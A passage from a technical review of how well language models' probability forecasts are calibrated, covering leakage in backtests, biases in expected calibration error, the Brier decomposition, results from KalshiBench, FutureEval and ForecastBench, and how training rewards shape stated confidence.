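The effect on calibration is less predictable, because a contaminated backtest can make a model look either better or worse calibrated than it is. Suppose a model would have said 50% for a set of events with even odds, but leaked information moves each forecast halfway to the outcome. The model now says 75% for the events that happened and 25% for those that did not. Its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.0625, but its ECE rises from 0 to 0.25, because the forecasts now look much too cautious. If the model remembers every outcome fully, both scores are zero, whatever its calibration on unseen events.

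### Leakage through search results

A model tested on past questions can find the outcomes if it searches the web. Most backtests try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the filter set to the day each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for leaks of information from after that date. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had one that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. In a sample of 134 pages, the model's grades matched those of human readers exactly on 76%, and most disagreements were between neighboring grades.

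The leaks took several forms. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. The sidebar of a 2016 article mentioned a December 2023 missile test. A page marked as last updated in 2020 described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions were sometimes clues too, as when a timeline of relations between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

Date filters also don't change how results are ranked. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, one of the top results was an article about the Electoral College. Few people would have connected the date with that subject before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

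To measure how leaked answers affect forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, different sets of pages for 93 questions. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With only the pages that contained major leaks, its score improved to 0.108. The average effect in a real backtest is probably smaller, because an ordinary search would mix those pages with dozens of clean ones, and because all 93 questions in this test had at least one page that revealed the answer.

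Some search systems leak much less. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a backtest whose developers measured leakage in 1.65% of search results. Even so, if a model reads 20 pages per question and the leaks are independent, 28% of questions would have at least one page with a leak.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching only copies of pages saved before the outcome. Using a second model to remove pages with later information is less reliable because it misses some of them. It also discards any misleading evidence those pages contained at the time, which makes the question easier than it was. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that every study list the ways later information could still leak in.

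### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Even with no leakage and a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the measured ECE will be above zero. In a bin of n forecasts that average p, the share of events that happen varies by chance around p, with a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). ECE uses the absolute gap between that share and p, so gaps above and below cannot cancel. If the error is roughly normal, the average absolute gap is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error.

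With 150 questions spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has 15. In the bin around 0.65 the standard error is 0.123, so the expected gap is about 0.10. Bins near 0 or 1 have smaller gaps. The average of √(p(1 − p)) over the whole range from 0 to 1 is π/8, or about 0.39, so for K bins and N questions

expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × 0.39 × √(K/N) ≈ 0.31 √(K/N)

With ten bins, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster is very close to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions. That is about 0.08 on 150 questions, 0.06 on 300 and 0.03 on 1,000. Turtel and colleagues measured ECEs of 0.043 and 0.057 on 965 questions, where perfect calibration with evenly spread forecasts would give about 0.03.

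Subtracting 1/√N from a measured ECE would be wrong, however, because the bias depends on the size of the true gap in each bin. The bias is largest when the true gap is zero. When the true gap is large, chance makes the measured gap too small about as often as too large, so the errors mostly average out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this by simulating forecasters whose true calibration was known.

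A similar simulation works for any set of forecasts, including ones that cluster near 0. The analyst treats each forecast as the true probability, draws a random outcome for each question and computes the ECE. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of values that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would produce. A measured ECE inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

Using fewer bins makes the expected calibration error (ECE) less noisy but can hide real errors. With a single bin, a forecaster who is far too high on half the questions and equally far too low on the rest has an ECE of zero. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample, and that bins with equal numbers of forecasts give less biased results than bins of equal width. They suggest using as many bins with equal numbers of forecasts as possible while the share of events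 that happened still rises from each bin to the next.

Another approach avoids the upward bias by fitting a correction to the forecasts on some of the questions and measuring how much it improves the score on the others. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that a poorly fitted correction can only lower this estimate, so the method tends to understate miscalibration instead.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

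Even with unlimited data, ECE measures only part of what makes a forecast good. The split of the Brier score that Murphy published in 1973 shows what is missing. It is the binned form of the split by Dimitriadis and colleagues, with "reliability" for miscalibration and "resolution" for discrimination. Let wₖ be the share of questions in bin k, pₖ the forecast there, qₖ the share of its events that happened, and ȳ the base rate. The average penalty in the bin is

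qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

by the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the remaining step. Averaged over the bins, qₖ(1 − qₖ) equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)², so

BS = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The Brier score decomposition splits the score into reliability (lower is better), resolution (higher is better) and uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. The decomposition is exact if all the forecasts in each bin are the same. Otherwise, small extra terms appear, as Siegert notes in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013).

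A forecaster who gives the base rate on every question has only one bin, with pₖ = qₖ = ȳ, so reliability and resolution are both zero. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing events that are likely to happen from those that aren't. The table compares this forecaster with one whose forecasts are also perfectly calibrated but spread evenly from 0 to 1, on questions where half of the events happen.

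| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Expected ECE on 150 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every question | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.08 |

The flat forecaster has the better expected ECE only because all its forecasts fall in one large bin, which reduces noise. Ranking by ECE alone would usually put it first.

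Paleka and colleagues give an example with a hundred cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% has an ECE of zero. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five favorites (20%) becomes pope and none of the others do, so the ECE is about 0.01. But the second forecaster has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099), because a resolution of 0.0019 outweighs a reliability penalty of 0.0005. ECE can also depend heavily on where the bin boundaries fall. If the first of ten equal bins includes the value 0.10, all hundred forecasts fall into it and the second forecaster's ECE drops to 0.00025.

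Small samples also inflate the reliability term, by about 0.011 for the evenly spread forecasts on 150 questions. They inflate resolution by nearly the same amount, so the Brier score itself is unbiased. Siegert gives formulas that remove most of the bias from the separate terms.

### Error bars and questions that share a cause

The bootstrap is a simple way to get error bars. From a test with 300 questions, a program draws 300 at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. If the model answered each question ten times, the program has to keep those ten answers together, since they aren't ten independent tests. More runs reduce the noise from sampling the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. To compare two models, the program should compute the difference between their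 scores on the same questions in each draw. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that combining this pairing with averaging over runs can detect much smaller differences.

The bootstrap tends to increase the upward bias of ECE, because resampling adds random variation to frequencies that already contain some. The simulation with random outcomes is the better test of whether a forecaster is miscalibrated.

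Ordinary bootstrap intervals also assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. The result of the 2024 US presidential election affected many questions about American policy in 2025. A forecaster who assumed the right winner would have done well on all of them.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the later coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third. The calibrated forecast for each later toss is 50%, with an average log penalty of 0.69. A forecaster who always says two thirds averages 0.64 if the later coins favor heads and 0.87 if they favor tails. This is worse on average, but it beats the calibrated forecaster half the time. If another forecaster always says one third, one of these two will almost certainly win a long contest.

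If scores within groups of m questions have correlation ρ, N questions give about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25, 300 questions are equivalent to 150 independent ones. The usual correction is to resample whole groups instead of single questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can do this. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research proposals, resampling groups widened the intervals by 11 to 27%. The effect could be larger for forecasts that all depend on one election.

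Test designers have to decide which questions to treat as related. Zhang and Stadie group questions by source and month, which is easy but misses links between questions from different months. Metaculus gives related questions less weight. Neither method helps if one event affects nearly the whole test, so Paleka and colleagues recommend running several backtests with different information dates, chosen so that an election, for example, is still undecided in only one of them.

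### Comparing with human forecasts

Researchers often compare a model with a prediction market or a panel of people, and the comparison is only fair if both had the same news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that markets and models both become more accurate as the resolution approaches. In Douven's test, the final market prices had a Brier score of 0.098, but they reflected news from long after the models' training had ended. When he used the price on each model's cutoff date instead, the market's score was between 0.125 and 0.232. For Mistral 7B, with a cutoff in March 2023, this reduced the ratio of the model's score to the market's from 4.2 to 1.8. A model that searches the web should be compared with the market price when it makes its forecast.

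Comparisons across different questions are harder to interpret. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, a public test for people and models, answered their questions in mid-2024. Models now answer different questions, and ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but any such comparison does depend on how accurate the adjustment is.

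A model may also copy the human forecast. When ForecastBench included market prices in the prompt, GPT-4.5's answers had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Metaculus prevented copying in its 2026 test by keeping its professionals' forecasts private. The professionals had three days for each question and the programs answered in the last 90 minutes, so a professional who answered early and never updated was relying on slightly older news. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the market price and scoring how much it improves on that price.

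## What tests on real events have found

In some tests, a language model gives a probability immediately, with no access to news. Others test forecasting systems, which search the web, run one or more models several times and combine the answers. Without search, the models of late 2025 were overconfident and at best slightly more accurate than forecasting the base rate. The best systems of 2026 are about as accurate as expert human forecasters, but nearly all the published results for them are accuracy scores, which don't show whether events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time.

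### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The test, called KalshiBench, used questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs, and 40% resolved Yes. Each model saw the question and the resolution criteria but could not search. It wrote its reasoning, a yes-or-no answer and a number from 0 to 100.

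Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.120, about twice what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be likely to get on 300 questions. Merging neighboring bins in Nel's results gives this calibration curve for Claude:

| Forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20 to 40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40 to 60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60 to 80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
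| 80 to 100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

The forecasts were too extreme at both ends. The 21-point gap in the last row is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's forecasts near 50% were also too high. Its average forecast over all the questions was 44%, a slight lean towards Yes. Its Brier score was 0.227, which is better than the 0.241 from giving the base rate every time.

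Nel reports much larger errors for the other four models, up to an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Much of this error seems to come from confusion about what the number meant. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It must usually have reported its confidence in its own answer, as in "No, 90%", which the scoring treated as a 90% chance of Yes.

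Two of Nel's own figures support this reading. When GPT-5.2's number was above 90, the event happened only 34% of the time, yet the model's answer was right about 72% of the time. Both can be true only if most of those answers were a confident No. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 show the same mismatch, and the gap is wider for DeepSeek-V3.2 (31% and 85%) than for GPT-5.2.

It is therefore safer to compare each model's confidence in its answer with how often the answer was right. Nel also published these figures:

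| Model | Average confidence | Answers right | Answers wrong when confidence was above 90% | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 21% | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 15% | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 31% | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 28% | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 32% | 0.297 |

All five models were still overconfident. A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time when its confidence is above 90%. But the models' calibration errors look much smaller than the published ECEs. GPT-5.2's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 15 points, so its ECE is at least 0.15 and probably far below the published 0.395. That is closer to the range of 0.11 to 0.16 that Dai and colleagues found for open models' stated probabilities.

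The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports, apparently based on results from KalshiBench, that leading models' probabilities on prediction markets exceed the observed frequencies. The models' main error in that benchmark was being too sure of whichever answer they gave, rather than favouring Yes. About 120 of the 300 events happened, and the models answered Yes between 69 and 109 times.

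### Differences between subjects

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared language models' forecasts across six subjects. They started with about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and removed trivial ones, such as a daily coin flip. They then tested four models on 150 questions from January to July 2025, 25 for each subject. None of the models could search. In a second round, the researchers added up to ten news snippets to each prompt.

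Their scores have the same problem as KalshiBench's. On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each right answer would have added at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the score could not have exceeded

0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

The paper's examples use the confidence number in two ways. One forecast of No has a confidence of 0.34, apparently the probability of Yes, while another has 0.85, apparently the probability of No.

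GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have no impossible scores of this kind. Their ECEs were as follows:

| Subject | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news | Claude 3.7, no news | Claude 3.7, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Politics | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Entertainment | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Finance | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Technology | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
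| Sports | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

These differences are hard to interpret, because with 25 questions in ten bins even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.2. Most of GPT-5's figures are close to that. Geopolitics does look easier than the other subjects, since both models also had their best Brier scores there (0.14 and 0.12 without news). This may be because dramatic events in international politics seldom happen by a given date, so a model can do well by answering No.

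The KalshiBench scores also need to be compared with base rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score on elections (0.172) than on sports (0.193), but it beat the base rate on sports and not on elections. Only 21% of the election questions resolved Yes, so forecasting 21% every time would have scored 0.165. On sports, forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.227. Claude also beat the base rate on entertainment (0.187 against 0.231). It did much worse than the base rate on 19 "mentions" questions, which ask whether someone will say a particular word (0.357 against 0.233). On the 85 questions about politics and companies, its score works out at about 0.27, against 0.25 from their base rates.

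*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports a larger test, in which six models forecast 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with no search and no text beyond the question itself. On the half that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Three of the four had training data that ran past the start of that period, so leakage may have helped them, but the fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score. The newer Opus 4.6 did slightly worse, by 0.009.

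The Claude models scored between 0.195 and 0.208 on 243 sports questions, close to Opus 4.5's score on KalshiBench. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, however, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. If the ranking of subjects can change this much between two versions of a model, a general claim such as "language models are good at geopolitics" isn't very useful. Someone who forecasts in one subject would do better to test the model they intend to use on a few hundred resolved questions from that subject.

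Li, Li and Cong describe the Claude forecasts as hedged, which suggests that they were often moderate and seems to conflict with the extreme forecasts on KalshiBench. The prompts may explain part of the difference. On KalshiBench, the model had to choose Yes or No before giving a number, while Li, Li and Cong asked only for a probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give higher confidence to an answer when it is presented as their own, and choosing an answer first could similarly raise their confidence in a forecast. No one seems to have compared the two prompts on the same future events.

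### Why models are overconfident

Nel suggests several causes of overconfidence. One is that people who rate answers in training may prefer confident ones. Another is that a model reasoning at length collects arguments for its first guess. GPT-5.2 had the worst published calibration on KalshiBench and wrote far more text than any other model.

The evidence for the second explanation is weak. The scoring problem inflated GPT-5.2's error, and KalshiBench did not test the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Metaculus did in its spring 2026 tournament, using eight pairs of forecasting programs that could read the news. The version with more reasoning scored better in all eight pairs. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. The tournament's logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence heavily, so longer reasoning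 probably did not make these programs much more overconfident. The effect may be different when a model cannot look up new information. Sarfati and colleagues found that when all the articles were already in the prompt, reasoning made an open model more confident in its leading answer but hardly more accurate.

News can also cause errors. In one example from Karkar and Chopra, a model was asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, it correctly answered No, but it switched to Yes after reading headlines about record highs. On another question, a model read headlines that tariffs on China were likely to rise to 150% and wrongly predicted that they would exceed that level by the end of June. On a third, the model correctly predicted that applications for MATS, an academic program, would open in March, but changed its answer to No after the search returned pages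 about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Averaged over the six subjects, news improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.228 to 0.212 and worsened Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.235 to 0.250.

False memories of past events may also contribute. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about 1,300 prediction-market questions that resolved in 2023 and 2024. A memory scored 1 if the outcome and the supporting details were right, 0.5 if only the outcome was right, and 0 if the outcome was wrong. For example, one model remembered that Anna Sawai won an Emmy for best drama actress but gave the wrong date for the ceremony. The researchers grouped questions that a model could not recall at all separately.

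For each forecasting question, one study found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well the model remembered them. Models did worse where they had misremembered similar events. Their squared error was about 0.20 higher when all ten memories were wrong than when all ten were partly correct, but only 0.07 higher when they remembered none of the ten. The analysis compared different models on the same question, so the pattern isn't simply due to hard questions also being hard to remember.

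This is only a correlation. Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose training data included little text about a subject might both recall facts about it incorrectly and forecast it badly. The resolved questions are also older than the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have recalled some outcomes from training data instead of forecasting them. On open questions, the researchers could measure only the distance from the market price, and the market may be wrong.

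Squared error also does not separate overconfidence from other mistakes. The memory test provides more direct evidence. The models were less confident when they recalled a wrong outcome than when they recalled a right one, but still confident enough to get high Brier scores. False memory is therefore a plausible cause of overconfident forecasts. A useful test would be to correct the false memories in the prompt and ask for the forecast again.

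### Forecasting systems against professionals

Systems with search do much better. In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus compares forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professionals whom it selects for their record on the site. Metaculus also runs its own bots, which use a fairly simple procedure:

1. Search for news about the question.
2. Put a summary of the news into a prompt of about 30 lines, with the background and the resolution criteria.
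3. Ask the model how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about.
4. Remind the model that the world usually changes slowly, and ask for a probability.
5. Repeat the forecast five times and submit a combined answer.

The best of these came 18th out of 173 bots in spring 2026. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research in parallel before forecasting, though nobody has shown that this is why it won. It is also unclear how much the choice of search tool matters. Metaculus ran eleven versions of a DeepSeek-R1 bot with different research methods, including one that did no research. The highest-scoring version was not clearly better than most of the others.

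For the main comparison, Metaculus takes the ten bots that did best on separate questions and combines their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It does the same for the professionals. If an event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(p(bots) / p(professionals))

where each p is the probability that team gave to the event. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score for each season. The last column of the table converts it into the probability the bots would typically have given to an outcome that the professionals gave 70%.

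| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of a 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

In spring, the teams answered 99 of the same questions, and the 95% interval for the score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Neither the summer gap (p = 0.935) nor the change since spring (p = 0.784) was statistically significant. The real improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Individual professionals still did well in summer, when four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

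In spring, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better than the professionals on questions about quantities and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These differences may not appear in later tests, because there were only 63 yes-or-no questions and fewer of the other types.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced its latest findings in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Another model reviews their reasoning before the final forecast.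 The system's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41). The same was true of systems from xAI (p = 0.15 and p = 0.16) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14).

These p-values mean that the test did not detect a difference, though one may still exist. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead. It also warns that the adjustment for comparing current systems with the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

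The comparison also depends on the type of question. ForecastBench generates some questions from data series such as stock prices and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on the market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment about unusual events.

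Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that distinction. The institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases help a lot with both. Good Judgment adds that nobody has examined whether the top systems make their own forecasts or mostly combine market prices. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports a concern that AI developers can enter many systems. The best of many entries will probably have been somewhat lucky.

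Copying market prices would affect calibration as well as accuracy. A system that repeats the price from a well-calibrated market will be well calibrated on those questions, but this is little evidence of how well calibrated its forecasts will be for a company's internal decisions, where no market exists.

### What equal accuracy implies about calibration

Metaculus' spring analysis and the institute's announcement compare accuracy and give no calibration curves. A system could match the professionals while being less well calibrated if it was better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The FutureEval scores put some limit on how overconfident the bots can be, because the logarithmic score penalizes large errors heavily.

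Suppose that events happen 72% of the time and a bot gives them 96%, roughly GPT-5.2's error at high confidence on KalshiBench. Compared with a forecaster who correctly says 72%, the bot's average score on such questions is

100 × [0.72 ln(0.96/0.72) + 0.28 ln(0.04/0.28)] ≈ −34

A team that often made errors of this size could hardly have come within about a point of the professionals. Smaller errors would be much harder to detect, because a forecast of 90% when the true frequency is 85% loses only about 1.2 points per question, and the spring interval was about seven points wide. The results therefore make severe overconfidence unlikely in the best bots, but do not rule out errors of five percentage points or more.

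These limits apply to the combined forecast of ten bots. Combining forecasts usually makes them less extreme, so a single bot could be more overconfident than the team. In earlier seasons, extreme forecasts were not always the main problem. In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus looked at the five questions where the bots had lost most heavily to the professionals, and found that the bots had forecast between 70% and 75%.

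### Models of late 2026

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test on real events with calibration results. It collected forecasts from seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 soccer World Cup. The models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes, some with web search and some without. A program stored every forecast before the result was known, so the results could not have leaked into the forecasts. Search improved the Brier score by only 0.023.

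The calibration curve for the models' averaged forecasts was close to the diagonal, with no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence. This is much better calibration than KalshiBench found, but it isn't clear that newer models are the reason. Averaging can hide overconfidence in the individual models. Soccer is also an unusually favorable subject because models have read about thousands of earlier matches, the three outcomes have fairly stable base rates, and models with search could look up betting odds.

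By contrast, a leading model was overconfident in a test from November 2026. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), the model estimated its chances of solving 87 open mathematical conjectures and then tried to solve them. Its average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Among 42 problems with forecasts between 50% and 59%, it solved about 5%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% each time. But its AUC was 0.714, so the forecasts helped identify the easier problems.

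The model had chosen the problems itself, which tends to favor problems whose difficulty it underestimates. Forecasting one's own success also differs from forecasting an election or an inflation figure, so the model might not be as overconfident about outside events. The result does show that a model can be strong at mathematics and still be poorly calibrated.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers AI forecasting agents nearly as good as the best human forecasters but "sometimes too confident in their reasoning". He works with the forecasting company Preseen and has seen its agents at work, but he gives no figures.

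The KalshiBench finding therefore still holds for the models it tested, but it may not describe their successors. No public test seems to report a calibration curve on future events for models released in fall 2026, alone or in systems with search. No recent test breaks down calibration by subject with enough questions to be reliable, either. The World Cup result covers only one sport, and the largest test of plain models, by Li, Li and Cong, includes none newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

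## How training changes calibration and spread

Most published calibration results describe models that have been through several stages of training. A company first trains a model to predict text, then adjusts it to produce answers people prefer, and often rewards it for solving problems correctly. Some researchers add a stage in which the model forecasts events and earns a reward that depends on the outcome.

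Any of these stages can change how much a model's probabilities vary between questions and how much they vary between runs on the same question. These changes are easy to confuse because both can look like growing confidence. In this invented example, a model answers two questions three times each, before training and after two kinds of training.

| | Question A | Question B | Range across questions | Spread among runs |
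|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30, 40, 50% | 50, 60, 70% | 40 to 60% on average | 8 points |
| After training of one kind | 10, 10, 10% | 90, 90, 90% | 10 to 90% | 0 |
| After training of another kind | 40, 40, 40% | 60, 60, 60% | 40 to 60% | 0 |

Suppose two models have lost all their spread, so each gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. Events like A happen 40% of the time, and events like B happen 60% of the time. The first model answers 10% for A and 90% for B, which is badly overconfident, while the second answers 40% and 60%, which is calibrated. Repeating the questions a hundred times would not show which model is calibrated, because neither model's answers would vary.

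Calibration and spread are not separate when the forecast is the share of runs that answer Yes, because the forecast is 0 or 100% whenever all the runs agree. Much of the research on preference training measured probabilities of this kind.

### Preference training and token probabilities

Preference training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people preferred when comparing answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that token probabilities were less calibrated after this stage than before. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites that report and work by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that preference training can concentrate a model's probabilities on a few answers.

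The two kinds of training reward different things. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Training on text uses the log score, which is best when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability a, its expected reward is

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

which is highest at a = 1. The model should always answer A, and its token probability for A then says nothing about the 40% chance of being wrong. The same happens if the reward measures what people like instead of what is right.

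In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why training on text tends to produce calibration without anyone aiming for it. A model that puts 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time could lower its log loss by moving some probability to other answers. They argue that training finds such easy improvements, provided the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

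In one experiment, researchers sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Models trained only on text were well calibrated when they answered directly, while chat versions were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was clearly miscalibrated. The original model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated.

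Reasoning also disturbed calibration, sometimes toward underconfidence. When text-only models reasoned through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but many runs reached a different one. Treating the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the probability that it was right would have understated its reliability.

*Mapping from Meaning* reports that question wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from Llama 2's chat version than from its base version. Repeated runs of one prompt may therefore agree with each other more than agents with different prompts would.

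Lost calibration can often be restored. Kadavath and colleagues largely did this by raising the temperature, and *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) does it with further fine-tuning. That paper also found DPO the worst calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) corrects a chat model's confidence by using a text-only model as a reference. On medical exam questions, this cut the ECE of one version of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.252 to 0.054.

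All these tests used questions with known answers, and most examined token probabilities or sampled answers. Stated probabilities can stay better calibrated after preference training. GPT-4's stated probabilities had an ECE of only 0.024 in the trivia test by Tian and colleagues.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Models that learn to reason usually earn a reward for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and added a Brier penalty to the reward:

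R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete.

| Reward | Right answers | ECE | ECE on six other sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
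| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The correctness reward does not seem to have improved calibration on the training task. The model's ECE fell because it got more answers right, and its confidence hardly varied across questions. The ECE and the Brier score both equal the share of wrong answers (0.37), as they would if the model stated a confidence near 100% on almost every question.

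Prompting did not work as well as the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only to 0.34.

The reward needs the correctness term because a Brier penalty alone has a loophole. A model could deliberately give a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and pay no penalty. With both terms, an answer that is right with probability p, and a confidence of p, earns

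p − p(1 − p) = p²

on average, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. A log penalty would not work here. The expected reward would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p below about 0.65, so a surely wrong answer would often pay better. Yes-or-no forecasts don't have this problem, since the model only states a probability and cannot choose what event to put it on.

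Damani and colleagues also found that, after training with the combined reward, repeated analyses of the same answer gave similar confidences on most questions, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly. On unfamiliar questions, though, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%, so they were too high despite being consistent from run to run.

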